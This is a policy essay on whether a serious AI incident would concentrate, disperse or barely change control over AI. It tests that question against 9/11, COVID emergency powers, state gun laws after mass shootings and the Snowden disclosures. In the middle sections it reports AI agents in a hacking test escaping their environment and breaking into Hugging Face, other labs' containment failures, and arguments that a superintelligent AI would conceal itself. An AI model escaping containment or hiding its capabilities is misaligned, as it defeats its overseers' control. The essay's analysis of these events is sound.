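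Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, thinks decentralized defense has limits. In a 2025 discussion, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he notes that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they cannot give everyone body armor. His priority is that the most powerful AIs at any time are trustworthy, and he thinks having many weaker ones would not help enough. He nevertheless agrees with Vitalik Buterin that building one dominant AI is not the only path. In the same thread, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, doubts that disasters lead to preparation, since Covid did not bring massive investment in defenses against the next pandemic. If Yudkowsky is right, an incident is more likely to disperse control without anyone planning it than through deliberate effort.

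Some advocates are mainly concerned about competition. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that if a handful of closed developers dominated American AI, regulatory capture could produce rules that keep newcomers out. It also argues that anyone can inspect an open system for flaws, whereas only a company's own staff can examine the inner workings of a closed one. It opposes a ban on Chinese open-weight models, comparing such a ban to US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices and less choice at home.

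Thierer, of the R Street Institute, warns that state ownership would bring favoritism, censorship and weaker competition. One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to decide which routes US airlines could fly and what they could charge. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to help fix the board, concluded that the airlines' influence over it was so entrenched that only abolishing it would help consumers. Kahn then worked with Congress to dismantle it, a clear case of deliberately dispersing control.

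Yet Thierer does not want rule-making to disperse. Thierer called for a single national policy framework for AI in testimony to Congress, and separately warned of a "Sacramento Effect" of excessive state and local mandates. Someone can therefore favor both many competing labs and a single rule-maker.

The table separates what these writers want from what they expect.

| Writer | Wants | Expects or fears |
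|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | More developers, several regulators | Drastic federal action if government neglects resilience |
| Buterin | Defensive tools in many hands | Central authorities may mishandle AI as they did Covid |
| Brookings | Strong open and closed developers | Other countries lead in open models if US rules penalize them |
| Thierer | Competing private labs, one national framework | State and European rules squeeze US developers |
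| Ng | Open research, reliable access | More investment in alternatives to US closed models |
| Ball | Open weights as insurance against government control | Five hard years for open models, then growth |

Ball is the clearest example of someone who predicts an outcome without liking it. Ball thought the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic made it more likely that a global consortium, perhaps with money from sovereign wealth funds, would eventually build a shared model. Ball called this a "socialist outcome" that would probably be bad for the world. Lambert wants open models to succeed but did not welcome the June shutdown. In *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance*, Lambert (2026) warned advocates who were celebrating the shutdown that similar action against an open model was very likely.

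### Whom a frightened public turns to

The main objection to this case is that frightened people want protection and will accept central power to get it. After September 11, Americans at first supported measures that curtailed civil liberties, and trust in government rose to its highest level since the Kennedy administration, according to Davis in *Negative Liberty*. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) predicts that an AI disaster could bring a wave of restrictive regulation. It cites an estimate that reactor construction worldwide fell by 72 percent after the Three Mile Island accident. That decline does not show that control over nuclear power spread.

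The reply is that whom the public asks for protection depends on whom it blames. In *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, Davis and Silver (2004) surveyed Americans nationwide shortly after September 11. The more threatened people felt, the less they supported civil liberties. But people who trusted the government less were less willing to give up liberties for security, however threatened they felt. Davis wrote in Civil Beat (2015), when trust in the government was very low, that public support for surveillance also depends largely on who is under suspicion.

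This evidence supports the reply only indirectly. The attackers in 2001 were foreign, so the survey could not show how people react when they hold a company or their own government responsible. If people blame a lab but still trust the government, the objection probably holds and they will want officials to take over. The reply is more convincing if the government shares the blame or people already distrusted it.

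Public trust can also fade before temporary powers become permanent. An Independent Institute review of Davis's book describes how support for a president usually rises when the president takes military action, then declines over the following months and years.

Narayanan and Kapoor give historical examples of government control expanding and of it being rolled back. Terrorists' use of dynamite contributed to an expansion of FBI surveillance. The US government also restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, but court rulings and executive action eventually reversed the restrictions. One difference may be that the public blamed the bombers for dynamite attacks, whereas many programmers in the encryption dispute came to see the government as the threat.

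## The case that an incident changes little

The case that an incident changes little is that public alarm usually fades before anybody takes power away from the labs. The incident drops out of the news, people find in it support for what they already believed, and the companies that controlled AI beforehand still control it. The cases for concentration and dispersal both assume that the alarm lasts long enough for somebody to take that control away.

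Many of the people who argue that an incident would change little wish it would change a lot. Writers on AI risk use "warning shot" for an event that does limited harm but reveals a much larger danger, and several of them doubt that warning shots work. They mostly want to halt the development of superintelligence, which is a separate matter from who controls AI. If a government seized the labs after a disaster and kept building, control would have moved, but these writers would still consider the warning a failure. Their explanations are useful here because whatever keeps a legislature from halting AI will often keep it from taking control of AI too.

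### Attention and interpretation

Political interest in AI safety has already collapsed once. Britain hosted an "AI Safety Summit" in November 2023. By early 2025 the series had become the "AI Action Summit" in Paris, where US Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggests changes of government and growing competition over AI as possible reasons, so boredom may not be the main cause of the collapse.

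Some incidents get little attention. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) lists several from the nine months before August 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to automate 80 to 90 percent of the work in several successful attacks. The story made front pages, but the biggest response in Washington was a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. Between December and February, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, which drew even less reaction.

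In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. On August 3, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its data on the incident, and the leaders of a House subcommittee asked its chief executive for a briefing. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the incident got attention partly because the labs stressed its importance. Anthropic had disclosed an earlier escape by one of its models, but the disclosure was deep in a 244-page document and few people noticed. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that OpenAI published more than the law required. The companies whose control is at stake therefore have much influence over which incidents the public hears about.

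People disagree about what even a famous incident means. The essayist Gwern (2024), in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Because a near miss does little harm, one person sees a narrow escape and another sees proof that the danger was exaggerated. People interpret the Cold War's false alarms in both ways.

Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, imagines an AI that runs the machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* (2026) adds the worry that people's sources of information have become too poor for a warning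 to get through.

The reactions to the Hugging Face intrusion fit this account fairly well. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that people already skeptical of AI risk told the journalist Casey Newton that the intrusion was a marketing stunt, that software has no intentions, or that the agents were imitating hacker stories in their training data. Hugging Face's chief executive, whose business benefits from open-weight models, promoted the view that the episode showed their value. The economist Tyler Cowen took some comfort from how little damage the agents did. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* compares this to a cancer patient feeling reassured because the first symptom is a mild cough.

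But some people did change their minds, or at least their behavior, after the incident. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that the company had paused training. OpenAI still decides when to end a pause like that.

### The labs as the remedy

On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a more specific reason to expect inaction. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they argue that a superintelligent AI would not expose itself with a clumsy attack that humans could stop, so any disaster that people survive would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI. People may then act only against the kind of danger they have just seen.

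In one imagined scenario, a terrorist uses AI to make a bioweapon. The labs could reply that the danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must quickly build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the labs could say that a smarter model would have detected the deception. Either argument would give the labs a new reason to keep building AI.

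*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) predicts that a cyberattack would also change little. When Anthropic reported the Chinese operation in 2025, it said it would keep developing Claude because defenders need the same abilities as attackers. People could stop accepting this argument if attacks kept disrupting daily life and they concluded that AI defense wasn't keeping up.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main precedent is Covid. Before the pandemic, biosecurity experts were already worried about gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous. In August 2025, this research was still largely unhindered around the world, even though the possibility that it had caused the pandemic might have seemed reason enough to end the riskiest experiments. The US government did seem inclined to stop funding it. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that partisanship had made the subject harder to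 deal with.

They also give a counterexample. The United States responded to September 11 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to do so. A small AI disaster could likewise give prepared politicians an excuse to ban superintelligence. People who want to nationalize the labs or protect open-weight models could use it too, so the argument that an incident changes little is weakest where somebody already has a plan and the votes to pass it.

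Presenting the labs as the remedy might not even preserve their control. A government that pays for the pandemic-defense AI may also want to decide who can use it, which would be a step toward soft nationalization.

### Harm that the public never feels

When one AI company's agents break into another AI company, most people can reasonably treat it as the industry's own problem. They couldn't if the agents had shut down an airport or a hospital. Hugging Face also worked with OpenAI on the response, whereas many other victims would have sued and kept the story in the news.

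Two cyberattacks that did not involve modern AI agents support this point. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier. They never touched the controls, but the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and Americans lined up for gasoline. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* concludes that visible disruption to everyday life matters more than technical sophistication or physical damage.

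However, public harm can't be the whole explanation. The theft of Mexican government records affected far more ordinary people than the Hugging Face intrusion did, yet American officials reacted much more strongly to the intrusion. The victims' location and OpenAI's fame probably mattered too.

### When warning shots have led to international agreements

An international agreement is a demanding test of whether a disaster changes anything, because governments have to accept limits on themselves. Since the 1970s, disasters have tended to produce agreements when the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, the main countries' interests aligned, and a workable solution was ready. A trusted institution that could bring countries together and draft a text has also helped.

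| Warning | Cause and reach | Interests and available solutions | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Clear cause, no significant harm abroad | US regulators could fix the faults themselves | No treaty, only voluntary safety reviews |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Known chemicals, worldwide harm | Manufacturers had substitutes they could sell | Montreal Protocol of 1987, a binding treaty |
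| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout from one reactor across much of Europe | Both Cold War blocs belonged to the UN-linked nuclear agency | Two binding conventions within five months |
| Covid, from 2020 | Disputed origin, worldwide harm | Rich countries competed for vaccines, and the US and China blamed each other | A 2025 treaty without the US or direct enforcement powers |

Severity alone does not explain these results. The Fukushima reactor accident of 2011 has the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. The ozone treaty depended on preparation. Scientists had warned about the chemicals in 1974, but industry lobbying held off regulation for about a decade. A few famous cases can't show which condition matters most, especially because the conditions tend to occur together.

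AI would probably meet few of these conditions. If a model helped to crash a financial market, its developer, the bank using it and an outside attacker could all blame each other. No international body for AI combines technical expertise with its members' trust as the nuclear agency does, and the United States and China see each other as rivals in AI.

Even an international agreement may do little to change who controls AI. The Chernobyl conventions require countries to notify others of accidents and set up a system for mutual help, but they did not take any reactors away from their operators. The Montreal Protocol went further by restricting what companies could make. Under an AI treaty modeled on the Chernobyl conventions, governments would learn more about what the labs had done, but the labs would remain in charge.

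### Whether incidents add up

Some disasters do change who decides. After the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in many countries, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked before selling them, which gave federal regulators a lasting say over the industry.

Other incidents have an effect only later. The US nuclear industry responded to Three Mile Island by founding an institute to inspect plants and compare their performance. Operators around the world copied the institute after Chernobyl. Anyone who judged Three Mile Island's international effect in 1980 would have missed this.

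AI incidents could add up in a similar way. By August 24, when LawAI (2026) co-hosted a policy event, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious containment failures within a few weeks. Astral Codex Ten finds some hope in this, since people who ignore a predicted problem may pay attention once it starts happening. Gwern would instead expect people to get used to each new failure and stop seeing it as a warning.

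People also dispute which comparison fits AI. Drug scandals and reactor accidents mostly threatened other people, so politicians could wait for one before acting. An AI that escaped control could kill the politicians too, and if they came to believe this, they might treat it like a hostile foreign power without needing a disaster first. Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent, but not a very encouraging one. After 1945, the US and Soviet governments both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but couldn't agree on the details, even though they had seen Hiroshima. Convincing politicians of the danger may be even harder than getting governments to agree on a response. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) claims that most of the people who shape and enforce AI policy do not think the problem exists.

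Events after July 2026 give mixed support to the view that an incident changes little. Members of Congress promoted new bills, including one that would require AI companies to be able to shut their models down quickly, though Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cautioned that it might be too soon to credit the intrusion for this. In September, some House Democrats asked to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). But by September 29, the Senate's bipartisan safety talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. The White House's September accord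 with the labs added no legal requirements.

Public attention lasted longer than this view predicts. In an October poll, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In November's exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidates (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The exit poll combined AI with data centers, so we can't tell whether voters were thinking of rogue agents or their electricity bills.

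Democrats won both chambers of Congress and intend to try to prevent AI's worst harms (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). But any bill has to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation (Londono, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats, with 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Public concern could therefore stay high for two more years without changing federal control of AI.

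### How this differs from dispersal by default

If neither Congress nor the president acts after an incident, no new central authority emerges. This is consistent with both the "changes little" view and dispersal by default. The two differ on whether states, customers or foreign governments take up the control that the federal government leaves unused. If an incident changes little, states hold hearings, customers complain but keep using the labs' products, and the labs keep their share of frontier compute.

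The two outcomes can look alike for months, partly because states were already passing AI laws before the incidents of 2026. A new state law is evidence of dispersal only if the state probably would not have passed it without the incident and state officials go on to use a power it gives them. States do have the opportunity to pass such laws. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have full control of six more state governments than before.

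The letter that the attorneys general sent to OpenAI in August could provide an early test of whether an incident disperses control. If it leads to a court order or a settlement that restricts how OpenAI tests its models, state officials will have gained some control. If it leads only to a briefing and an archive of preserved data, OpenAI will continue to decide for itself how to test its models.

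## Do disasters move authority to the center? Evidence from past crises

Each of the three views can be checked against past disasters. If incidents concentrate control, authority should have moved toward national governments or chief executives after a crisis and stayed there. If they disperse it, more legislatures, agencies, states or private citizens should have ended up with a say. If they change little, the laws a few years later should look much as they would have without the disaster. Political scientists have studied such aftermaths for decades, mostly in the United States.

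### Why some disasters change policy

John Kingdon's 1984 account of policymaking in Congress drew on interviews with people who worked on health care and transportation. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019) describes the account's three streams, which run largely independently of each other. The problem stream consists of conditions that people want the government to fix. The solution stream consists of proposals that experts and advocates have already worked out. The politics stream includes who holds office, what interest groups want, and what politicians believe the national mood to be. Policy changes when somebody joins all three during a short window of opportunity.

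A disaster can create an opportunity to change policy, but it doesn't determine the solution. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. The official commission on the attacks began work more than a year later, so legislators had chosen their solution well before anyone had finished investigating the problem.

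Kingdon also noticed that events reinforce each other when they come close together. A second accident can make the first look like part of a trend rather than a fluke. The people he interviewed mentioned aviation accidents only in 1979, after a midair collision over San Diego and a crash in Chicago within a year of each other.

Birkland narrowed Kingdon's idea of a focusing event so that researchers could measure it. Under his 1997 definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public almost simultaneously. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will get. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 did not fit the definition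 because experts had expected a pandemic and the harm spread gradually across the world. An AI system that shuts down a hospital network would fit the definition well, but a slow rise in AI-assisted fraud would not, even if the fraud cost far more.

What happens after a disaster depends a good deal on organized groups. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified in Congress more often and made a point of naming the spill, while oil companies' representatives testified less and preferred to talk about spills in general. The spill broke a long deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

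The nuclear industry, by contrast, was eager to testify after Three Mile Island, because the accident had done no visible damage and the industry could argue that its backup systems had worked. An AI lab whose safeguards stopped an attack halfway could make the same argument.

The law also limits how a national government can respond to public alarm. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, people blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded schools. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security. Birkland attributes this partly to the Constitution, which makes it hard for Congress to restrict entertainment, and partly to local control of schools. Congress has more power to regulate AI, since the leading companies sell across state lines. But it would face similar limits if an incident led people to demand changes in how schools or police departments use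 AI.

### Breaking up a closed circle of decision-makers

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observe that attention is scarce, so Congress can argue about only a few prominent issues at a time and leaves most others to small communities of specialists. When one interest dominates such a community, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call it a policy monopoly. A policy monopoly has an institution in charge and a favorable public image that discourages outsiders from interfering.

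An accident or scandal can spoil that image. Outsiders then feel entitled to step in, and they often rewrite the rules so that the insiders have to share power. The new rules can remain in place long after the public loses interest. On this account, a shock to a policy monopoly should usually give more people a say in policy.

Nuclear power is the standard example. The Atomic Energy Commission and a single joint committee of Congress once dominated US nuclear policy, helped by the industry's image as a source of cheap, safe energy. As critics drew attention to the dangers, several congressional committees and a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, took over. This divided authority among more bodies, though all of them were federal. The old arrangement had collapsed by 1974, five years before Three Mile Island, so that accident could not have caused the change.

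Advocates who fail in Congress can also turn to courts, agencies and state legislatures, which Baumgartner and Jones call policy "venues". *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* describes how Mississippi's attorney general promoted new legal theories against the tobacco companies, which other states then copied. The eventual settlement cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars.

Public attention can also shift control of an issue toward the central government. During the major urban disorders of the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings all increased together. Congress passed a large crime bill in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The new programs included grants to state and local governments, so Washington gained influence over work that states and cities continued to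 do. Baumgartner and Jones's theory explains why a shock brings in new participants, but it does not predict which level of government will gain most.

The White House and the labs only partly control AI policy in late 2026, since state legislatures and attorneys general already have a say.

### Mass shootings and state gun laws

US mass shootings help researchers study how lawmakers usually respond to disasters because there have been many similar events in places with different politics. Case studies of famous disasters can't show this. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) studied shootings from 1989 to 2014 in which a gunman killed at least four other people in a single incident unrelated to gangs, drugs or other crime. They included only shootings in which at least three of the dead were not relatives or romantic partners of the shooter.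 They identified 169 such events using FBI records, news reports and two existing databases.

The authors then collected all 20,409 firearm bills that state legislators introduced between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199 became law. Eight hired readers, who did not know the study's purpose, classified summaries of the laws. Two readers judged whether each law tightened gun control, loosened it, did both, did neither or was unclear. They agreed only 52 percent of the time, so the analysis of direction uses just the 37 percent of laws that both readers said tightened gun control or both said loosened it. These shared classifications matched the authors' own more than 90 percent of the time.

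The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in a state that had a shooting with the change in other states over the same period. Suppose that gun bills rise from 16 to 20 in the state with the shooting and from 16 to 18 elsewhere. National trends would have taken the first state to 18 anyway, so the estimated effect of the shooting is 20/18, or about 11 percent, rather than the full 25 percent. The authors' model does this for all states and years together:

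E[y] = exp(α + λ + δt + β·Shoot + γX)

In this equation, y is the number of bills or laws in one state in one year. The term α stands for everything constant about the state, λ for whatever affected all states that year, and δt for the state's own trend over time. Shoot equals 1 if the state had a mass shooting in the previous year and 0 otherwise, and X covers other conditions such as unemployment. The term β is the number of interest, and a value of 0.14 means about 15 percent more bills, because e to the power 0.14 is about 1.15.

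Luca and colleagues found that a mass shooting led to 15 percent more firearm bills the next year, or 2.4 extra bills in the average state. Each additional death raised the number by 2.3 percent. This is a large response to events that caused about 0.13 percent of US gun deaths. By a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting had as much effect on the number of bills as 125 ordinary gun homicides.

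More bills need not mean more laws, and the effect on laws depended on which party controlled the legislature.

| Change in the year after a mass shooting | Republican legislature | Democratic legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills introduced | Up 48% | Up 11%, not significant |
| Gun laws enacted | Up 32% | Up 7%, not significant |
| Laws that loosen restrictions | Up 115% | Down, not significant |
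| Laws that tighten restrictions | No significant effect | No significant effect |

"Not significant" means chance could plausibly explain the estimate. The 115 percent increase is large, but it starts from a low base. The readers agreed on the direction of about 1,200 laws, roughly one per state per year, so a doubling may amount to about one extra law.

The study found clear evidence that Republican states loosen gun laws after a shooting, but not that Democratic states tighten them, though people sometimes summarize it as showing both. Laws tightening gun restrictions did increase significantly after shootings that killed ten or more people, under both parties, but this result comes from just 11 combinations of state and year. After the 2018 Parkland shooting, which killed 17, Florida's Republican legislature both tightened and loosened the state's gun laws. It raised the minimum age for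 buying any gun to 21 within weeks, and the next year it allowed more teachers to carry guns at school.

Parties may use a crisis to promote issues on which their voters already trust them. Gun-rights supporters were also better organized during the period, when gun-control organizations had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2025) found that shootings do not change how individual state legislators vote on firearm policy, whatever their party and however close the shooting was. The majority can still pass more of what it already wanted after a shooting, because more gun bills can come to a vote without any change in legislators' minds.

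The same kind of event can therefore move states apart, though the evidence that they move in opposite directions is incomplete. After an AI-assisted attack, one legislature might restrict open-weight models because the attacker used one. Another might protect them, arguing that hospitals and banks need the same tools to defend themselves, much as Texas legislators expanded a program that trains teachers to carry guns. Neither side would have changed its mind, but the United States would have more rule-makers who disagreed with each other.

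Disagreement can also reach local governments. More than 400 cities and towns in 20 states have passed "Second Amendment sanctuary" resolutions opposing the enforcement of new gun restrictions, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. But state laws override many local gun rules, so cities often have little power to set their own.

### Emergency powers during and after COVID-19

COVID-19 quickly concentrated power, though mostly in state governments. States hold most public health powers under the US Constitution, and governors exercise many of them alone in an emergency. *Following the Science?* reports that 42 of the 50 governors issued stay-at-home orders within 19 days.

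The federal government also expanded its role. It used an emergency law, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, to protect more kinds of health workers from lawsuits, so that pharmacy technicians and ambulance crews could give COVID-19 vaccines. Davis and Dedon note that the change lasted as long as the emergency declaration. The federal government thus used central power to let more people do a job that state licensing rules had restricted. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) went further by banning many evictions nationwide, until the Supreme Court ended the ban in August 2021.

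The reaction in the states began during the pandemic. Between January 2021 and May 20, 2022, state legislators introduced 1,531 bills on emergency health authority, and 191 became law, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research (2023) at Temple University. Sixty-five of these laws limited emergency authority, while 17 strengthened public health powers. *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders* (Moran-McCabe and Baumle, 2022) has a narrower count, covering only laws in effect that limited emergency orders by state officials. Marginal Revolution's *Restrictions on state public health authorities* (2023) quotes a broader *Washington Post* analysis, which found that Republican legislatures had passed nearly all the limits. BTPM (2026) carried figures on laws that make it harder to declare a health emergency.

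| What the count covers | Period | States |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on emergency orders (Moran-McCabe and Baumle) | January 2021 to May 2022 | 21 |
| Limits on emergency authority (Center for Public Health Law Research) | January 2021 to May 2022 | 25 |
| Limits on public health authority of any kind (Marginal Revolution) | 2020 to March 2023 | At least 30 |
| New restrictions on declaring emergencies (BTPM) | Since the pandemic | 11 |

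The Commonwealth Fund gives a much higher figure, nearly 200 laws curtailing health officials' powers. That appears to be Temple's total of 191, which also includes laws that expanded those powers.

Some of the new laws gave power to legislatures. In Montana, only the legislature can now renew an emergency declaration. Other laws moved power from local governments to the state. In *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022*, Platt, Moran-McCabe and colleagues (2023) counted 30 laws that override local governments' use of particular disease-control measures. In Florida, a local health order can last only seven days, and the officials who issue it have to show that no narrower rule would do. Such laws took power from mayors who wanted stricter rules than the governor, even where the laws were celebrated as a defeat for overreaching government.

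Some laws took a power away without giving it to anyone else. North Dakota bars state officials from telling people to wear masks, which leaves the decision to individuals. Kansas and Utah weakened officials' ability to quarantine people who may be infected (Stein, 2026, *Weakened public health powers could hamper states' outbreak responses*). Georges Benjamin, head of the American Public Health Association, compares such limits to telling the police they can't arrest people. The law professor James Hodge is less concerned and welcomes some added accountability for measures as restrictive as quarantine and closures.

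Legislators could not always limit a governor's emergency powers. In North Carolina, the governor had lifted all statewide restrictions on the general public by the end of July 2021 but kept the underlying emergency powers. Republican legislators argued that the state had created those powers for short events such as hurricanes, but the governor's veto limited what they could do, as *An evaluation of North Carolina science advice on COVID-19 pandemic response* explains. Across the country, only seven of the 191 laws passed over a veto. A governor could therefore keep emergency powers that a majority of legislators wanted to remove, and a president might do the same after an AI incident.

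The backlash has lasted for years in many states. In June 2026, Stein reported that more than half of the states had changed their emergency health powers since the pandemic and that many had weakened them. States were still adding limits in 2025, when Montana barred local health boards from requiring vaccines or medication as part of quarantine, according to the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO). The Trump administration has also reined in the CDC, partly because of the backlash. The published counts cover new laws but not repeals, so they do not show how many of the laws from 2021 and 2022 remain in force.

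Under the ratchet effect, emergency powers shrink only partway back after a crisis. But in many states, health officials ended up with less authority than they had before the pandemic. The ratchet effect may still hold for federal spending, and it partly holds for state governments that took over decisions from cities. For emergency health powers, however, COVID-19 is a good example of how concentrating authority can lead to its reversal. The reversal required a legislature that opposed the executive and could get past a veto, which is why it succeeded in some states and failed in others.

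### Whether crises still rally the public

A leader who wants emergency powers benefits if frightened people set aside party loyalties. In Gallup's polls, approval of President George W. Bush rose from 51 percent just before September 11 to 90 percent two weeks later. President Trump's approval rose only from 44 to 49 percent in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Deeper partisanship in 2020 may explain part of the difference, but a foreign attack, unlike a virus, also gives people an enemy to unite against.

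*Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy* (Reny, Newman and colleagues, 2024) provides more systematic evidence on how a divided public reacts. It uses the near-random timing of highly publicized shootings over a decade to measure their effect on internet searches, social media discussion, petitions and political donations. All four surged after these shootings. Some surges leaned toward gun control, while in others both sides became more active. Shootings that got little publicity had little or no effect.

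Reny and colleagues measured engagement with an issue, not support for a leader, so their results don't rule out a rally around the leader. But they suggest that shared alarm can give both sides of an old argument more energy and money. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that support for pandemic restrictions also varied with people's politics. A president who sought control of the labs after an incident would probably get some initial goodwill, but much less than Bush had in 2001.

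AI may be an exception for now. People in both parties distrust the big labs, and opinions about AI follow party lines less closely than opinions about guns, so a bipartisan response is easier to imagine. It would become less likely if one party sided with the labs or if the incident involved a system the president had personally promoted.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Famous disasters are a biased sample. Researchers write about Exxon Valdez and September 11 because so much happened afterwards, and they can only identify a focusing event by its effects. Luca and colleagues avoided this problem by including every shooting that met their definition, but their method compares states with each other, so it cannot detect a response that affects the whole country at once, such as a new federal law. This matters for AI because a major incident would probably be national news from the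 first day. COVID-19 also provides only one case, regardless of how many state laws followed it.

Researchers could test this better by choosing AI incidents by size, before anyone knows how politicians will react, and tracking the obscure ones as well as the famous ones.

AI incidents could also unfold much faster than legislatures can respond. Many state legislatures have to wait for their next session before they can act on a shooting. A law passed a year after a shooting still applies to much the same guns, but a year after an AI incident, the model that caused it may be obsolete. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) notes that institutions for nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness developed over decades of practice. Severe AI incidents may leave too little time to learn this way, so the people who have to cooperate in a crisis might be discussing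 their plans for the first time. A legislative backlash like the one that followed COVID-19 might then come too late to matter.

The greatest difference may be who has the expertise. Governors could close businesses on the advice of state health departments, and legislators could later limit those departments, because the government already had the power. Most people who understand frontier AI systems work for the companies that build them. A legislature that wanted to limit an overreaching official's authority might find that a lab had made the important decisions. If the legislature wanted to give an official new authority, it would first have to find one who could judge the lab's explanation of what went wrong.

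## When the state is blamed: the Snowden disclosures

The Snowden disclosures are probably the best precedent for an AI incident in which the public blames the state, because they concerned the government's own conduct. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied and given to journalists. The government could not present itself as the rescuer, as it can after a hurricane or a shooting.

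### Blame for the government and its suppliers

The first story, in *The Guardian*, revealed a secret court order that made the phone company Verizon give the NSA records of millions of customers' calls every day. The next described PRISM, a program through which the agency obtained emails, chats and files from Google, Apple, Facebook and other US internet companies. *Data Nationalism* (Chander and Lê, 2015) lists more than 35 world leaders and Petrobras, Brazil's largest company, among the NSA's reported targets.

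At first, the internet companies looked like accomplices. That changed somewhat in October 2013, when *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA had also tapped the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centers. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *10 Years After Snowden's First Leak, What Have We Learned?*, Snowden's lawyer, Ben Wizner, says the government looked for the few points in the companies' networks where data passed unencrypted and collected it there. The companies now had their own grievance against the government, and they could reassure customers and keep the NSA out by adding encryption. Wizner thinks officials would say off the record that the leak's biggest effect was to make tech firms less cooperative. As Snowden's lawyer, he has a motive to think the leak mattered, but what Apple and WhatsApp did next fits his claim.

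### The spread of encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. In 2013 most web pages and email crossed the internet unencrypted, so anyone who tapped a cable could read them. The engineers of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set out to change this. They exchanged more than 1,000 emails about one short statement, which was published in May 2014. It calls pervasive monitoring "a technical attack" that designers should counter where possible. *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations*, by Farrell, Badii and colleagues, describes the work that followed, including a new version of the main standard for protecting web connections.

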